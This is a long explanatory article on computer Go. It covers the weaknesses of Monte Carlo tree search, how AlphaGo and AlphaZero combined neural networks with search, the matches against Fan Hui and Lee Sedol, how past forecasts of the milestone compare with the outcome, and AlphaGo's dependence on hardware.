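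Suppose Black's group touches eight empty points and White's touches six. White needs eight moves to capture Black, and Black needs only six to capture White. A human player can see by counting that Black will win the race and should play elsewhere for now.

Playouts give a different answer. In a simple model, the players fill the 14 points in random order, and the group that runs out of empty points first dies. Black survives if the last point filled is one of Black's eight, which has a probability of 8/14, or 57%. Running a million playouts would only measure that 57% more precisely. Real playouts are less random than this, but Rimmel and colleagues found that they too may give each side about a 50% chance in a race that one side has clearly won.

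The search tree could correct the mistake if it reached the end of the race, but that takes at least 11 plies. Black can fill White's six points in 720 different orders, and White can play its five replies in 6,720 ways, so nearly five million sequences lead to the same result. Some programs save work by recognising positions they have already seen, but they still spend much of their time comparing equally good moves. People treat such moves as interchangeable and read straight to the end.

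More playouts can make the program play worse. Bourki and colleagues gave MoGo a position in which Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere. With 1,000 playouts MoGo chose a good move every time, but with 30,000 it did so only 58% of the time. In the simple model, if Black wastes a move by filling one of White's six points, Black's share of random wins rises from 8 in 14 (57%) to 8 in 13 (62%). This may explain the result, because the program can detect this false improvement more reliably with more playouts.

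The same researchers added a specialised solver to work out who would win the race. In a position where Black had to join the fight at once, using the solver to guide the search raised MoGo's share of good moves from 32% to 79%. In the position where Black should have stayed out, it didn't help. When the researchers instead used the solver only to discard playouts that contradicted it, the share of good moves with 30,000 playouts fell to zero. The solver could determine who would win the race, but not how many moves each side could play elsewhere without losing it. No version with the solver beat the original in self-play.

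Several fights at once make the errors worse. If Black needs to win two separate races, and playouts give Black 57% in each, the program estimates the chance of winning both at about 33%. It may therefore rate a game it has already won as a likely loss. Couëtoux and colleagues note that each fight may be simple on its own, but a search of the whole board has to mix their moves, which makes the combined problem too deep.

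MCTS programs also struggled to save moves for later. In a situation called ko, Go forbids a player from immediately recapturing a single stone if that would repeat the previous position. The player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, so strong players keep such threats in reserve. Programs tended to use them up early to gain one point, because the fight in which a threat would matter often lay beyond the search tree, where near-random moves decided the result.

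Programmers responded by putting more Go knowledge into the playouts, and Zen did so more than most. But this made each playout slower, and programmers had to write much of the knowledge by hand. Couëtoux and colleagues concluded in 2013 that "the key bottleneck remains the encoding of human expertise", as it had been for the programs of the 1990s. Algorithms remained a bottleneck to strong play on the full board until neural networks learned much of this knowledge from examples.

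## How did AlphaGo work?

Like earlier Go programs, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, but it added two neural networks. The policy network suggested likely good moves, and the value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. The networks learned from games much of what programmers had struggled to write down. DeepMind first trained a policy network on games between strong human players and improved it through self-play. It then used the improved network to generate games for training the value network.

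### Networks that predict expert moves

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers train it by running it on examples and adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring its answers closer to the correct ones. The new Go programs used convolutional networks, which treat the board as an image of 19 by 19 points. Each layer computes new values for every point from a small patch of the previous layer around that point. In AlphaGo's policy network, the first layer covers two points in each direction, and each of the next eleven extends that reach by one point. The final value at a point can therefore depend on stones 13 points away.

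Researchers had tried small networks in Go since the 1990s, with modest results. In December 2014 two groups showed that larger ones could do better. For *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained an eight-layer network on a single graphics card for about four days. It predicted the next move in 44.4% of positions from strong players' games on the KGS server, compared with about 41% for the best earlier method. Without any search, it won more than 85% of games against the older program GNU Go and 12% to 14% against Fuego, one of the stronger MCTS programs. Clark and Storkey estimated the network's rank at 4 or 5 kyu.

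The other network had twelve layers and predicted 55% of expert moves. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared it with a 6-dan human player, who guessed about 52% on a sample of the same positions. Extra layers made the network play much better, as a three-layer version won 62% of games against GNU Go and the twelve-layer version won 97%. The twelve-layer version also won almost half its games against the MCTS program Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts per move, but only 11% when Pachi ran 100,000.

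All four members of this second group later worked on AlphaGo, so their network was an early step in that project. Clark and Storkey, who had independently reached a similar result, suggested that the next step was to have a network propose moves to an MCTS program. Maddison and colleagues had already made a first attempt at this, and their network with search beat the same network without search in 87% of games.

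Facebook was also combining neural networks with tree search. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes its program, darkforest, whose best networks learned to predict the next three moves instead of one. They predicted the immediate move only about two percentage points more accurately than the network of Maddison and colleagues, but the strongest of them beat Pachi at 100,000 playouts in 73% of games. It reached 3 dan on KGS without search and 5 dan with MCTS, which Tian and Zhu considered level with Zen and Crazy Stone. At least three groups were therefore working on neural networks for Go by 2015, and two of them had combined a network with tree search.

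### Three stages of training

AlphaGo's training began by imitating human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. They kept a million positions for testing and trained a 13-layer policy network on the rest. For each position, training raised the probability the network assigned to the human's move. The inputs described the stones, the number of empty points next to each group, how recently each stone had been played and a few other features, including whether a ladder would work.

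The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of the human moves in the test positions, but it averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took about 55 milliseconds per position. In matches, AlphaGo used a smaller version that predicted 55.4% and took about 5 milliseconds. When both versions guided a search with the same time limit, the more accurate one won only 5% of games because it was too slow.

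The team also trained a much simpler move predictor for playouts. It matched small patterns of stones and was right only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second.

The second stage was self-play. A copy of the policy network played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random so that the network would not learn to beat only the latest one. After a win, training made every move the network had played in that game slightly more likely, and after a loss, slightly less likely. This rewarded some bad moves in games the network won anyway, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins than in losses.

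The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 playouts per move. Maddison and colleagues' network had won 11% against Pachi.

The third stage produced the value network. The first attempt trained it on the human games and failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

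The team therefore generated more than 30 million self-play games and took only one position from each. The imitation network played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The program then played one legal move at random, for variety, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The value network learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move. Its error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so it was no longer memorising.

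AlphaGo's value network judged a position with a single calculation. Another way to judge a position is to have the strong self-play network finish the game many times and count the wins, but a hundred such playouts of about 150 moves each require 15,000 network calculations. Silver and colleagues found that the value network's single calculation was nearly as accurate.

### How the search used the networks

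AlphaGo's search repeated the steps of MCTS, and DeepMind calls each repetition a simulation. The first change was in how the program selected moves inside the tree. It gave each move a score and followed the highest:

score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
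- N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position.
- n is the number of those that continued with this move.
- c is a constant that controls how widely the program explores. AlphaGo used 5.

The second part of the score is an exploration bonus like UCT's, except that it includes P. UCT gives equal bonuses to moves it has tried equally often, while AlphaGo gives larger bonuses to those that a strong player would be likely to choose.

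Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations from it:

| Move | P | Simulations | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B | 44% | 39 | +0.08 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| C | 1% | 1 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

AlphaGo tries B next, whereas UCT with its constant set to 1 would choose C. In a position with 250 legal moves, UCT spends much of its time on moves like C, which AlphaGo rarely tries.

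AlphaGo can still try moves with a low probability, because the bonus for an untried move grows with the number of simulations, N. After a million simulations, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.5, which may be enough for the program to try it. If the move then turns out well, its estimated value, Q, rises and the program returns to it.

The second change was in how the program judged the position at the end of each path. It ran a playout with the fast move predictor, which gave a result z of +1 or −1, and it also took the value network's estimate v. It combined them as follows:

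evaluation = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

AlphaGo set λ to 0.5, which gave the value network's estimate and the playout result equal weight. If the value network gives +0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, scored as −1, the evaluation is −0.3. After running its simulations, AlphaGo played the move with the most simulations, as earlier MCTS programs did.

The policy network trained only to imitate human players guided the search better than the self-play network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to concentrate on a single best move. A search needs several candidates to compare. The self-play network was still better for generating the games used to train the value network.

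AlphaGo did not use several standard features of earlier programs, including a library of opening moves and RAVE. RAVE gave no extra benefit once a policy network was suggesting moves.

### What each part contributed

The team measured the parts by removing them one at a time and playing a tournament between the resulting versions. Each version had the same machine and five seconds per move:

| Version | Elo rating | Compared with full version |
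|---|---|---|
| Full version | 2890 | |
| No value network | 2416 | −474 |
| No playouts | 2177 | −713 |
| No policy network | 2077 | −813 |
| Search with value network only | 1655 | −1,235 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 | −1,373 |
| Search with playouts only | 1457 | −1,433 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone was rated 1929, Zen 1888 and Pachi 1298. A difference of about 230 points corresponds to one amateur dan rank. Any two of the three parts were enough to beat every earlier program.

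Removing the policy network weakened AlphaGo most, even though the program fell back on a simpler pattern-based predictor instead of treating all moves alike. Removing the value network weakened it least, although that network was the newest part and position evaluation had seemed to be Go's central difficulty. With a good policy network, playouts alone evaluated positions better than the value network alone. But the two methods made different mistakes. The value network estimates how a game between strong players would end, while a playout follows weak play but reaches a final position that the program can score exactly. The version that used both beat the version without a value network in 95% of games.

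The ratings are approximate. The version without a value network was rated 239 points above the version without playouts, which implies that it would score about 80% against that version, but it won only 61% of their games. The test also doesn't keep the amount of work each part does constant, because when the team removed one network, the other could use all eight of the machine's graphics processors.

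Without any search, the policy network chose moves in milliseconds and was stronger than Pachi but weaker than the best commercial programs. It won 55% of games against a version of Pachi that ran 400,000 playouts per move, but only 8% against Crazy Stone. Adding search raised its strength by almost 1,400 rating points, so AlphaGo's strength came from both pattern recognition and lookahead.

Darkforest with search and AlphaGo without its value network had the same two main parts, a policy network and playouts. Darkforest only matched Crazy Stone, while that version of AlphaGo was nearly 500 points stronger, so the quality of the parts evidently mattered too. Tian and Zhu built a fast playout predictor as accurate as AlphaGo's, but their program played worse with it than with Pachi's hand-written rules.

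### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In a tournament against other Go programs, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games. When it gave its opponents a four-stone handicap, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. These programs had beaten top professionals a few years earlier when given the same handicap.

DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and three-time European champion, to its London office. Between 5 and 9 October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on many machines beat him 5–0 in a formal match. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. They also played five faster, informal games, of which Fan Hui won two. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count, but all ten are evidence of the program's strength. AlphaGo won eight of them, which corresponds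 to a lead of about 240 Elo points.

Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much harder opponent than Fan Hui. Before playing him, DeepMind enlarged both of AlphaGo's networks and trained them for longer. It also trained the value network on fast games played by the whole program, including search, instead of by the policy network alone, and repeated this several times. In a later DeepMind tournament, the new version had a rating of 3739, compared with 3144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. Some of that gain came from faster processors.

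AlphaGo won the match, held in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, played against a stone on the right side of the board, surprised the commentators. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls the move the apparent turning point and reports that AlphaGo rated it as good but thought no human would play it. A program that only imitated people would have passed over such a move, but AlphaGo could find it because search results can outweigh a low P. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes his reaction to the move: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

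AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game, but Lee won after playing an unexpected 78th move. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that the policy network had failed to guide the program to the right continuation. The selection formula makes this kind of mistake possible because the search spends little time on a strong reply if the network assigns it a low probability. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that the last game was close until near the end and that Lee resigned after 280 moves.

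Five games are too few to establish that AlphaGo was the stronger player. A player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games 19% of the time. Later results removed the doubt. In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

### Fewer positions than Deep Blue

Silver and Hassabis (2016) report in *AlphaGo* that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions against Kasparov than AlphaGo did against Fan Hui. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions per move, so AlphaGo must have evaluated no more than about 20 million per move. AlphaGo needed fewer because its policy network reduced the number of moves to consider and its value network judged each position more accurately.

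AlphaGo examined fewer positions than Deep Blue, but it did not necessarily do less computing, because it used more computation to judge each one better. One calculation by its policy network took about 5 milliseconds, enough time for a single Deep Blue chip to search about 10,000 positions. The count of positions AlphaGo examined also leaves out those it passed through during playouts, which may number a hundred or more per playout.

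### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), learned Go without any human games. It also used one network for both policy and value instead of two separate ones, took only the positions of the stones as input, and did not use playouts.

The method relies on the fact that a search usually chooses better moves than the network that guides it. Training begins with random weights and repeats a cycle:

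1. The program plays against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move.
2. It records how the search divided its simulations among the moves in each position, and who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts both records more closely.
4. The new network guides the search in the next games, provided that it beats the old one by a clear margin in a test match.

For each position, training reduces this error:

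error = (z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

The first term compares the winner, z, with the network's prediction, v. The second compares the share of simulations that the search gave each move, π, with the probability that the network gave it, p, and sums the results over all moves. The full formula also includes a small penalty on large weights. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search uses 60% of its simulations on it, training pushes the network's probability toward 60%. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it can improve on them again.

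In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It learned much that human players already knew, including standard corner sequences, but it came to prefer some sequences that professionals had not known. It learned ladders late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

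To find out whether human games would have helped, the team trained the same kind of network on the KGS games. This network played better at first and predicted human moves more accurately, getting 60.4% of them right. But within a day of training the self-taught program could beat it, and it ended up the stronger player.

The new network design also made the program stronger. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same games and combined each with the same search, so the differences in rating came from the design alone. Residual connections, which let a layer add to the output of earlier layers instead of replacing it, raised the program's rating by more than 600 points. Merging the two networks added about another 600.

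A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5185. Without search, its network was rated 3055, so search added more than 2,100 points. The network alone was still only about 90 points below the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier, in 2015, and that program had needed a large search to play at that level.

Before training, AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it the rules, a method of scoring finished games, a network suited to a square grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

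### Chess by the same method

AlphaZero applied the method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes only a few changes. The network predicted an expected score instead of a chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. The program no longer used rotations and reflections of the board, because a chess pawn moves only forward. Training updated a single network continually, without test matches between old and new versions.

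Convolutional networks seemed less suited to chess than to Go. They analyse the board by combining information from small patches, which suits Go because neighbouring stones affect each other, but a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move. Most researchers also believed that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess than MCTS. AlphaZero nevertheless surpassed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors.

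AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a first match of 100 games against Stockfish. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller test of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57%, or a lead of only about 50 Elo points. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings.

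AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish and 200 million for Deep Blue. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth as much time, which showed that brute force was not the only way to play chess at the highest level. AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on different kinds of processor, so we can't tell from the match which used computing power more efficiently.

DeepMind's method was general, but it trained a separate network for each game. A network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out. Others could reproduce the method from its published description, although Facebook had to work out several settings that DeepMind had left unclear to build its open version, described in *ELF OpenGo* (2019). After Facebook's program had finished training, doubling the number of simulations per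 move still added about 200 Elo points.

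## Was AlphaGo a decade early?

Google announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016, six weeks before the match against Lee Sedol. In the announcement, Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected it to take "at least another 10 years" for a computer to beat one of the world's elite professionals. They named no experts and cited no survey. Fan Hui, a 2 dan, was not one of those elite players, so the event that was supposedly ten years away did not happen until AlphaGo beat Lee in March.

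### Where the ten years came from

As the claim spread, people attributed it to a larger group of experts. A day later, Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, quoted Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go within a decade. Conn's own text attributed this view to "most AI researchers". Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had not expected the result so soon. None of the three said how many people held this view or cited a source.

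The best-known dated forecast by a named person came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone. He guessed "maybe ten years" in Alan Levinovitz's article on computer Go, which Wired published on 12 May 2014, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014). Few people knew the subject better, since Crazy Stone had beaten Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap in 2013. But this was one person's answer to a journalist, and ten years from May 2014 is 2024, not 2026.

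Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said the general expectation was a wait of five to ten years. His figure may therefore reflect the views of more people than Coulom's, but how many is unknown.

*ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016), a commentary published by the Information Processing Society of Japan, gives a reason for the ten-year estimate. It reports that in March 2015 a program played the former champion Cho Chikun, winning with four extra stones and losing clearly with three. People therefore put the gap to professionals at three stones or more and thought closing it would take about ten years. That is roughly three years per stone, much slower than programs had improved after 2006.

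Piet Hut, who was judging the weak programs of the 1990s, made the longest forecast. In 1997 he told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The blog post *Notch one more for computers* quotes this alongside Crazy Stone's win over Ishida.

These sources are three named people and an unknown number of unnamed ones. Go had no survey comparable to the 43 answers that Levy and Newborn collected for chess in 1989. In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when programs would reach 1 dan and when they would beat a world champion. His request is best remembered for a bet by John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, who thought the guesses too optimistic and staked $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Tromp won the bet by beating Many Faces of Go 4–0, but he lost 3–1 to Zen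 in January 2012.

### Forecasters who expected it sooner

Miles Brundage collected contrary evidence shortly before the Lee Sedol match. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), he wrote that he knew of no rigorous effort to find out what experts expected. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard recalled that game AI experts at a gathering around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress.

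Brundage's sample is also small, and he published it after the win over Fan Hui, when people who had been optimistic had good reason to say so. But it does show that experts disagreed, as does the IEEE Spectrum article by Schaeffer and colleagues, published the same year as Coulom's forecast. Schaeffer had once thought that no computer would beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime, but by 2014 he found it plausible that one would do so soon.

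The most accurate forecast Brundage found was a performance-trend forecast. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans in 2015. Brundage counts this as one year off. He also thinks Yamashita would have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015, because progress had slowed since 2011.

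A much older forecast was also fairly accurate. In August 1997, *Re: Computers and games* (Finney, 1997) reported the odds on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game whose players gave a 60% chance that a computer would become Go champion before 2020. Those odds put the even-chance date somewhat before 2020, only a few years from the right answer and more than seventy years closer than Hut's, although Finney took them to mean that the players did not expect a computer champion soon.

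#### A forecast from hardware alone

Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College made a hardware-driven forecast in August 2008, after MoGo beat Kim Myungwan with nine extra stones. One of MoGo's programmers had said that doubling the computation gave a 63% win rate against the old version. Hearn, in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, reasoned as follows:

- A 63% win rate is worth about half a stone, so gaining a full stone takes four times the computing power.
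- If speed doubles every two years, each stone takes four years.
- Kim thought that he would find it hard to beat MoGo if it had eight extra stones, so the gap was about eight stones.

Eight stones at four years each is 32 years, which gives 2040. Hearn found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable", and guessed that better algorithms might shorten the wait by a decade.

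The hunch was far more accurate than the calculation. By March 2012 Zen had beaten a 9 dan professional when given a four-stone handicap. Programs had therefore closed about half the gap in under four years, while faster hardware alone should have gained them less than one stone. Hearn's curve was the right kind, but the programs were improving several times faster than the computers.

### What the ratings would have predicted

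KGS ranks were a better basis for a forecast than intuition or hardware. However, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites David Fotland's warning that data from before programs played on KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

Later sources still differ by a rank or a year on Zen's strength. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a programmer's blog post, puts Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. But in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma reports 5 dan in June 2011. Part of the difference comes from time limits. One of the people behind that version of Zen estimated its strength at 5 dan in fast games and 4 dan in longer ones.

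The simplest method draws a straight line from an early rank to the latest one and extends it to 9 dan, where computer-go.info places the strongest professionals on the amateur scale:

years to wait = ranks still needed × years elapsed ÷ ranks gained

Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012. The best programs had then gained 11 ranks in the 5.7 years since mid-2006, and they needed three more. At the same pace this would take 3 × 5.7 ÷ 11, or about 1.6 years, so the forecast is late 2013. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, and for a forecaster working at the end of 2014, when Zen was still at about 6 dan:

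| Line starts at | Forecast made in March 2012 | Forecast made at the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, 6 kyu | 2016 | 2019 |
| Mid-2006, 6 kyu | 2013 | 2017 |
| Mid-2009, 1 dan | 2013 | 2018 |
| June 2011, 5 dan | 2014 | 2025 |
| March 2012, 6 dan | | Never |

Trend lines drawn in 2012 that start after the arrival of MCTS all reach 9 dan in 2013 or 2014, at least two years before AlphaGo beat Lee. The line that starts in 1997 gives the right year, 2016, but only by luck. It averages nine years in which programs barely improved with six in which they improved very fast, and it relies on a rank for Handtalk estimated from a few handicap games.

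A higher target makes all these dates later. Zen needed four handicap stones to beat a 9 dan professional in 2012, which suggests the gap was closer to three and a half ranks than three. If top professionals are at 10 dan, every wait in the table is a third longer, and the line from 2006 gives 2014 and 2018 instead of 2013 and 2017.

Go players who followed the programs were just as optimistic in 2012. In a poll attached to the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), 22 of the 27 votes were for a program holding 7 dan within two years, and nobody chose the option for three to five years. Zen first reached 7 dan in January 2016, nearly four years later.

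#### The slowdown

Soon after the poll, Go programs reached a plateau that lasted from about 2012 to 2015, according to Nobuo Araki's doctoral thesis, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* (2017). Zen was still 5 or 6 dan on KGS in March 2015, according to *The Power Report* (Power 2015).

A forecaster at the end of 2014 therefore had to decide whether the slowdown would last. Extending the lines from 2006 and 2009 assumes that it was a pause, and gives 2017 and 2018. The line from June 2011 covers mostly the slowdown and shows one rank gained in three and a half years. At that rate, the remaining three ranks would take more than ten years, which is close to what Coulom told Wired. His forecast was pessimistic, but it was a fair reading of the previous three years, when his own program had been stuck along with the rest.

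Coulom also spoke seven months before the move-predicting neural networks of December 2014, which were the best reason for optimism. Someone who saw how well they played and knew why MCTS programs had stalled could reasonably have favored the earlier dates. By January 2016, when Google repeated the ten-year figure, the forecasts behind it were probably out of date.

Brundage's later record is some evidence for trusting trends over conversations with experts. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that his predictions about AI had done only slightly better than chance overall. They did best where he could extrapolate numbers or knew the area well, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts. His earlier forecast for the Lee Sedol match also extrapolated numbers. About ten days before the match, he extended DeepMind's curve of rating against processors to the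 match's longer thinking time and concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. Lee had said in January that he was confident he would win.

### Method, team and processors

AlphaGo differed from earlier programs in its method, the size of its team and the number of its processors. A forecaster could have missed any of these differences, and each would require a different correction.

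Neural networks had started to make other Go programs stronger before anyone outside DeepMind knew about AlphaGo. Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two people, gained two or three ranks within a few months. Zen's brief rise to 7 dan reportedly came from adding neural networks. The slowdown was therefore ending even without AlphaGo, and a forecaster watching KGS in late 2015 would have seen this.

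Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, goes further in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, writing that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard pieces, most of them familiar to the students in the course. If so, its method should not have been very hard to foresee. But students in 2026 learn a subject that AlphaGo helped to shape. Tree search, move prediction and learning from self-play were known in 2014, but a network that could judge a whole Go position was not.

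DeepMind's team was also much larger. Brundage puts it at 15 to 20 people, including specialists in computer Go, whereas one or two people wrote a typical program. Forecasting from programs' past ranks assumes that the effort behind them will continue as before. Coulom may have been right about how long programmers like him would have needed. The experts Champandard described had already agreed that progress depended partly on whether a large company joined in.

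The third difference was the processors. The version of Zen that reached 5 dan in 2011 ran on six PCs with 26 cores in total. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 graphics processors, by computer-go.info's count. That is 46 times as many CPUs as Zen had cores, an increase that would take eleven years if computing power doubled every two years, but only four years had passed. By this crude estimate, which ignores the graphics processors and the greater speed of newer chips, AlphaGo's hardware was about seven years ahead of the trend.

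Go programs had run on large machines before AlphaGo, however. MoGo used 800 cores in 2008 and still needed nine extra stones. Additional processors helped a program with neural networks much more, so no one can divide the surprise neatly into three parts.

Other programs give a rough idea of how long the method would have taken without DeepMind's resources. In July 2016 Zen beat a 6 dan professional with two extra stones, according to the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. By computer-go.info's conversion, this put Zen at about 6½ dan, two and a half ranks below the top professionals. Zen would have closed the gap by late 2017 at the pace of 2006 to 2012, or by late 2019 at the average pace from 1997 to 2012.

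DeepMind's people and processors therefore seem to have brought the win forward by one and a half to four years. The estimate is based on one game, and Zen's programmers had been able to read DeepMind's paper since January, so the wait might have been longer without DeepMind. But neural networks had just restarted progress, which makes the faster pace more likely.

### How many years early?

The table compares each forecast with March 2016:

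| Yardstick | Expected date | AlphaGo's win was |
|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | 2097 or later | At least 81 years early |
| Betting game, 1997 | 60% chance before 2020 | Within the expected period |
| Hearn's hardware calculation, 2008 | 2040 | 24 years early |
| Hearn's intuition, 2008 | 2018 | 2 years early |
| Yamashita, 2011 | 2015 | 1 year late |
| KGS ranks since 2006 or 2009, as of 2012 | 2013 | 2 to 3 years late |
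| Coulom, 2014 | 2024 | 8 years early |
| KGS ranks since 2006 or 2009, as of 2014 | 2017 or 2018 | 1 to 2 years early |
| KGS ranks since June 2011, as of 2014 | 2025 | 9 years early |
| Bowling, 2015 | By 2020 | At most 4 years early |
| Diamond, 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | 5 to 10 years early |
| Google's unnamed experts, 2016 | 2026 or later | At least 10 years early |

Hsu's brute-force forecast of 2007, which allowed ten years, was also within two years of the event.

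The choice of event matters less for Go than it did for chess. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, and it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. If forecasters meant a win over the top-ranked player, AlphaGo was about a year less early than each line of the table shows.

People who had extrapolated the programs' ratings expected something like the match, but the public had made no forecast and still remembers it as a shock. *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (2026), a South Korean newspaper article about Lee Sedol, says that in 2016 it was hard to imagine an AI even facing the best player of the day.

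Judging by the rating record, AlphaGo arrived one to three years earlier than a forecaster would have predicted at the end of 2014, if the forecast included the years before the slowdown. It was a decade early only compared with experts' guesses from 2014 to 2016. The few people known to have made those guesses were looking at programs that had stopped improving, and they did not know that Google had put a team on the problem.

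## How much did AlphaGo depend on hardware?

AlphaGo ran on far more processors than any earlier Go program. DeepMind measured how much the extra processors contributed by running the same trained program on different numbers of them, with two seconds per move. GPUs, or graphics processors, suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once.

| Setup | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
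|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| One machine | 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Many machines | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| Many machines | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
| Many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| Many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

The trained networks were the same in every row, so extra processors alone added nearly 1,000 points. They raised the program from amateur strength to above the level of Fan Hui, a professional rated 2908 on this scale.

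More than half of the gain came from adding the second GPU, probably because a single GPU had to run both networks. The last step, from 176 GPUs to 280, added only 28 Elo points. When those two systems played each other, the larger one won 53% of the games, which was within the margin of error of an even score.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of doubling computing power, because the number of CPUs and the way the program divided its work also changed. In a more controlled test, DeepMind kept the machine at 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and varied the number of search threads, each of which runs one simulation at a time. The five doublings from 1 thread to 32 added 190, 171, 101, 113 and 89 points. The gains shrank, as they had in chess and in earlier Go programs.

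More GPUs could not have turned the program that beat Fan Hui into the one that beat Lee Sedol five months later. The later version was about 600 points stronger. At the rate in the last rows of the table, 40 to 70 points per doubling of GPUs, that gain would have taken between 500 and 20,000 times as many GPUs. DeepMind did switch to TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, but 48 of them are unlikely to have provided that much more computing power. Most of the gain probably came from larger and better-trained networks.

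### Would AlphaGo have worked in 2005?

Brundage inferred from DeepMind's figures that AlphaGo depended on the hardware of its time, and suggested that the project had perhaps only just begun to make sense. He thought the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier, and might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman strength ten or twenty years later.

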